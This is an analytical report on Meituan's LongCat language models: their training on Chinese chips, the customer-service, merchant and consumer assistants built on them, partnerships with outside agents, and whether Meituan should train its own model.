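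The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.0 was the first trillion-parameter system trained and run entirely on a Chinese-made cluster of this size. When the weights were released, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed that their chips supported the model, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). *美团LongCat-2.0宣布开源，王兴称AI是“必答题”* (陆, 2026) specifies that they had adapted it for inference, which means running a finished model. In their announcements, the three companies didn't say whose chips were used for training. Meituan is also an investor in Moore Threads and MetaX, so it has a second reason to want Chinese chips to succeed.

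The Chinese chips' small memory also makes the finished model hard to run. Huawei's Ascend A2 has 64 gigabytes. At 8 bits per parameter, LongCat-2.0 takes up 1,600 gigabytes, which fills 25 of these chips and leaves no room for the text being processed. For LongCat-2.5, the team stored the expert parts of the network at 4 bits per parameter, which roughly halves the space they need. In Meituan's tests, the system read and wrote about 40% more text in a given time than an 8-bit version, with similar results on the tasks tested, according to 秦 (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*.

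Long inputs cause similar trouble in training. The team trained LongCat-2.5 on sequences of up to a million tokens, which it had to spread over many chips. It rearranged the work so that most data traffic stayed within groups of chips joined by fast connections. In one test of fine-tuning on long texts, each chip got through 86% more work than with a standard method.

### Priorities and distance from the strongest models

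The larger releases are mainly for coding and for agents that work through long tasks, and the team has put much of its engineering into making these models cheaper to run on Chinese chips. It also works on video, images and speech. On the team's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, Meituan describes the aim as making AI more useful in the physical world. With LongCat-Next, the team tested one way to do this, turning text, images and speech into the same kind of token. According to GeekPark, the team feared this would lose fine visual detail, such as small print in a photograph, but found that it worked as well as the usual method under the same training conditions.

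In June, Meituan said users had found a preview of LongCat-2.0 close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, but behind Opus 4.8. LongCat-2.5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on several standard tests, and above Opus 5 on some. According to Caixin, Anthropic released those two models in May and July 2026, so LongCat-2.5 was about three to six months behind on these tests. The gap with the strongest models available in November could be larger, because the comparison leaves out anything released after July.

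### Public information on safety

No public description of a LongCat safety team or a policy on dangerous capabilities has turned up. Meituan's published results for LongCat-Flash-Chat do include safety scores for harmful content, crime, misinformation and privacy. Those categories mostly concern a chatbot's answers, whereas the newer models can also write software and use tools. The LongCat-Video model card makes developers and users responsible for obeying the law on data protection, privacy and content safety. LongCat-2.5's MIT licence lets anyone run the model commercially or train it further without asking, so Meituan can't supervise what other people do with their copies.

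## How the models are used in delivery and local services

Meituan uses language models in staff tools, merchant software and consumer assistants. It has published a good deal about how its customer-service system performs, but very little about whether consumers want the assistants. The staff tools combine LongCat with other developers' models, so their results don't always measure LongCat's own performance.

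### Tools for staff

AI coding tools wrote about 27% of Meituan's new code in early 2025, and over 95% in one department in 2026. The two figures don't measure growth, because the first covers the whole company and the second covers one department, which may have adopted the tools early. Neither measures how much of the code engineers had to correct.

CatPaw began as a coding tool, but Meituan has since used the name more broadly. A Wallstreetcn headline from July 2026 describes CatPaw as an all-purpose agent platform covering 90,000 staff, and later reports use the name for Miaoshou, a product for merchants. A usage figure for "CatPaw" can therefore refer to any of these.

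Meituan's sales staff also have AI assistants. Around the 2025 Spring Festival, the assistants collected updated information from 1.2 million merchants and cut the sales team's workload by 44%, according to Dolphin Research. In customer service, a pilot of an agent built on LongCat raised efficiency by more than 20% and customer satisfaction by more than 7.5 percentage points.

In October 2025 Meituan published the design of its customer-service system, WOWService, which handles issues such as late riders, refunds and invoices. The engineers train a general model in four further stages. First they continue its pretraining on a mix of service conversations and general text, with general text making up about 80% so that the model keeps its other skills. They then fine-tune it on good example conversations, and train it on pairs of better and worse replies. The last stage is reinforcement learning,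 which rewards the model for choosing the right remedy and the right company rule. In fine-tuning, fewer than 10,000 carefully chosen examples worked as well as an earlier set of more than a million, and cut the training cost by 99%.

During a conversation, the model looks up Meituan's current rules, so staff can change a policy within minutes without retraining the model. It writes its reply and the matching command, such as a refund, in a single output. An earlier version used separate models for the two, and the reply sometimes didn't match the action taken. The main agent can also use specialised agents, including one that makes phone calls and one that interprets customers' photos.

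Meituan reported these results for successive versions of the model:

| Version | Satisfaction measure 1 (lower is better) | Satisfaction measure 2 (higher is better) | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat base version | 52.9% | 27.2% | 57.4% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 38.6% | 40.6% | not given |
| Trained on its own good conversations | 28.2% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| Trained on corrected bad conversations as well | 25.4% | 52.7% | 20.3% |

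Meituan did not define either satisfaction measure. The gains it advertised, about 27.5 and 25.5 points, are the finished model's improvements over its starting point (the last row against the first), not over human agents or the system customers had before. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of each gain.

Meituan ran a live test of a method for making replies on its telephone service warmer and more personal, with roughly 13,000 cases in each group. The share of problems resolved rose from 46.6% to 52.0%, and for after-sales complaints it rose from 38.1% to 54.5%. But what Meituan calls the "queue rate" also rose, from 30.0% to 34.6%. If that counts customers who went on to wait for a human agent, the better replies did not reduce the work left for staff.

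### Tools for merchants

Miaoshou (妙手, roughly "skilled hand") is a workspace where merchants can ask an AI agent to find problems in their business, suggest what to do and carry out tasks. It had served more than 2 million merchants by the time of Meituan's third-quarter results in November 2026, according to *美团2026年Q3财报* (勃潺, 2026). That is about one in seven of the 14.5 million merchants active on Meituan in 2024. The merchants counted as served could range from daily users to those who asked a single question.

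Zhineng Zhanggui ("smart manager"), an older tool for restaurants with tables, gives some idea of how much merchants use these products. It had served over 700,000 merchants, according to Dolphin Research's *Meituan (Trans)* (2026), a summary of the 1 June earnings call. By 20 September it covered about 1.3 million and had helped to solve about 8.6 million problems, according to 钛媒体's *美团：AI工具“智能掌柜”已覆盖全国约130万餐饮商家* (2026). That averages fewer than seven problems per restaurant since the tool began. The average will understate how much regular users use it, because many restaurants joined recently, but it is low for a tool meant to help run a restaurant every day. The latest version runs on LongCat and Miaoshou, and the same restaurant may well appear in both products' totals.

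*AI已进入餐饮门店管理日常，美团“智能掌柜”累计帮助商家解决约860万个问题* (2026), published in 每日经济新闻's promotional column, gives the most concrete example. Xushengji, a restaurant chain, used to have eight employees spend a day and a half each week compiling more than 50 measures for some 340 restaurants. The chain now gets the analysis daily from Meituan's Zhineng Zhanggui. Since August, head office has also been able to give instructions in ordinary language to Miaoshou, an agent that breaks the job into steps, writes inspection reports and saves the procedure for next time.

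Large chains have more data to analyse than a noodle shop, and they get more help from Meituan, which sends product and engineering staff to work with leading brands and connect their computer systems. It is hard to tell how much of Xushengji's improvement came from the model and how much came from having its data in one place.

Meituan also tuned LongCat-2.5 for this kind of work. In a demonstration that 秦 describes, the model built a profit statement for each of a brand's sales channels. It found that sales had grown by 23.2% while channel profit had fallen by 1.7%, then proposed different spending for each channel. This analysis is useful, particularly for merchants who have just been through a price war, but it is only one example, and Meituan selected it.

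### Assistants for consumers

Xiaotuan (小团) is an assistant in the Meituan app, located in the middle of the bottom menu. On the June call, transcribed in Futu's *美團2026Q1業績直播* (2026), Wang Xing described a typical request for a restaurant between two places that suits guests who don't eat spicy food. If the user then changes the budget, Xiaotuan keeps the other conditions and searches again. It uses customer reviews, information about places and a model Meituan trained for local services. A related health assistant explains medical reports, advises on medicines and lets users order them or book appointments.

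Xiaomei (小美) is a separate app for the same kind of errand. It had 1.69 million Android downloads by June 2026, equal to about 0.2% of the 770 million people who bought something through Meituan in 2024. The figure excludes iPhone downloads, and many people who download an app stop using it.

Meituan reported that Xiaotuan's users and requests both rose by more than 60% between the May Day and National Day holidays of 2026, but it did not publish the starting numbers. If the figures are totals for each holiday, requests per day rose by only about 14%, because the first holiday lasted five days and the second seven. If they are daily averages, daily use rose by more than 60%, though possibly from a small base.

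Chen Junyi concluded in a 虎嗅网 review of Meituan's third-quarter results that the company's consumer AI was slow-moving and had products but no scale. Wang's admission in June that Xiaotuan had yet to produce explosive results supports this conclusion. Meituan readily publishes totals for merchants, so the company would probably have announced Xiaotuan's user count if it had tens of millions of regular users.

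### What happens when an agent places an order

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent for dinner for four at seven o'clock, with nothing spicy, for under RMB 300. The work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | What the model has to do | What has to come from Meituan |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Work out the conditions and ask about anything missing, such as allergies | The saved address and, with permission, past orders |
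| Search | Compare menus and reviews, and rule out spicy dishes | Which kitchens are open, what they have left, current prices and delivery times |
| Payment | Show the final order and get the customer's approval | The price after discounts, and a link to a payment service |
| Delivery | Pass on updates | A rider, and the rider's location |
| Refund | Understand the complaint and apply the right rule | The order record, and the authority to return the money |

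A capable model matters most for handling requests, searches and refunds. Payment mainly requires reliable ordinary software, and delivery requires a courier on a scooter. Even in search, a model can't deduce facts that exist only in a restaurant's own records; Wang Xing has remarked that even Einstein could not know whether a restaurant has a free table.

Meituan's results are uneven on refunds, where a mistake costs someone money. Its engineers collected cases in which the customer-service model had failed and checked how many a newly trained version handled properly. The share rose from 66% to 100% for wrong solutions, but only from 28% to 30% for cases where the model should have offered compensation and hadn't. In most of those cases, customers would still have to know about the compensation and ask for it.

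### Serving other companies' agents

If live data and riders are scarce, then assistants made by others need them too. On the June call, Wang said Meituan would have to serve AI agents ("to A" in industry shorthand) as well as consumers and businesses. Meituan lets outside agents search for dishes, place orders and track deliveries, so customers don't need to open its app.

Its first big partner is Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and the chatbot Yuanbao. When someone asks Yuanbao for food, it passes the request to Xiaomei, which arranges the order with Meituan. (Both English records of the June call misspell Xiaomei as "Xiaomi", the phone maker's name.) Meituan also joined the first test of Xiaowei, WeChat's built-in assistant, in June. Wang said in November that the pilot was on schedule and that the priority was to get the whole service working smoothly within WeChat (赵, 2026,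 *美团回应与微信合作进展，CEO王兴最新发声*). He expects it to bring out demand that Meituan doesn't reach now. Neither company has published order numbers.

Chen lists practical questions that will decide whether these links bring steady business. Customers may not get the same discounts as in the Meituan app, the stock information could be out of date, and it isn't clear how smoothly the companies will handle payments, refunds and complaints between them. Restaurants also pay Meituan for prominent places in its app, and those places are worth less if an agent reads the list instead of the customer. An order from WeChat is good for Meituan only if it earns a reasonable margin and doesn't replace one the customer would have placed in the Meituan app.

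Alibaba owns both the assistant Qwen and the delivery service Taobao Instashopping, so it can settle discounts and refunds between its own departments. It can also accept losses on delivery if cheap meals bring people to Qwen. Meituan has to negotiate discounts and refunds with Tencent, which could later connect a second delivery company.

Meituan's bargaining position isn't bad, though, because Tencent has no delivery network. Chief financial officer Chen Shaohui told shareholders in June that Meituan had more than 70% of the market for orders above RMB 30, according to Momentum Works's translation, so an assistant without Meituan would miss most of the more valuable orders. Partnerships also let Meituan reach people through WeChat without first making Xiaomei popular. They seem sensible for a company whose own assistants are still small, but they leave Tencent in control of the conversation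 with the customer.

### Should Meituan train its own model?

The Einstein remark raises the question of why Meituan trains its own model. If its advantage lies in its data and riders, it could use another company's model with them. Other developers sell access to strong models, and several publish theirs for download. Meituan's own Tabbit browser offers rival models. The case for training a model in-house rests on cost, control, chip supply and fit to local services.

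Meituan answers so many routine questions that running a model itself can be cheaper than paying another company for every token. But it could run a downloaded model on the same servers and avoid the expense of training, so training its own saves money only if that model is much cheaper to run. Meituan has some evidence of lower running costs. Storing and processing numbers at 4 bits in LongCat-2.5, rather than 8, cut the wait for the first output by about 16% and the time for each later token by about 20%. However, engineers can compress downloaded models in similar ways, and Meituan has not published a comparison of total costs.

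Independence from suppliers is a strong reason for Meituan not to rent a model, particularly from Alibaba or ByteDance, which compete with it in local services. It is a much weaker reason not to use a downloaded model, because nobody can take back a file already on Meituan's servers, and customers' data can stay there too. The remaining risk is that developers stop publishing their best models, which would leave Meituan with an ageing one while it spent years building a team that could replace it.

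By training its own model, Meituan can design it around the limits of Chinese chips. But training takes many chips that could otherwise be used to serve customers, so a company short of chips might do better to rent models and leave the hardware to the supplier. The case for training is stronger if Meituan will depend on Chinese chips for years, because the experience of training on them may help it run every other model more cheaply.

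Wang's case for a model built on Meituan's own data has some force, because no outside developer has the company's records of deliveries, complaints and shop information. But Meituan's customer-service research shows how far a company can adapt another developer's model to its own business. Its engineers took Qwen2.5-32B, a free model from Alibaba, and trained it further to follow complicated business instructions. The model's average score on two tests rose from 64.5 to 72.9, close to the 73.6 scored by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

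In the same research, Meituan compared twelve general models on a customer-service test it had designed for its own business, without giving them access to its tools or internal knowledge. LongCat came third, with a usable answer in 34% of cases, behind ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 at 45% and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B at 38%. In-house training had not yet produced the best starting point for this work. Both higher-ranked models are available to anyone, Doubao as a paid service and GPT-oss-120B as a download. LongCat and its rivals have improved a great deal since 2025, so the ranking may be different now.

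On the August 2026 call, Wang said that training and running models entirely on Chinese chips gives Meituan an advantage in long-term cost and in control of its infrastructure. 金融界's *美团王兴：AI模型和产品将用于支持主业发展，不会成为“Token工厂”* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI proves its long-term value by solving real problems in real work. Meituan still buys outside AI alongside developing LongCat. The Tabbit browser fits that approach because its users may want a choice of models, while a refund system needs one that follows Meituan's rules.

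The reply is fairly convincing about insurance, since a company of Meituan's size can afford to keep a team that could carry on if rivals withdrew their models or chip supplies worsened. It makes a weaker case that building its own model improves food delivery, because Meituan could get much of the benefit by tuning a downloaded one. Meituan could test this by running Xiaotuan on LongCat for half its users and on a well-tuned outside model for the other half, then comparing completed orders, complaints and cost. It may already have done this internally, but no result has turned up.
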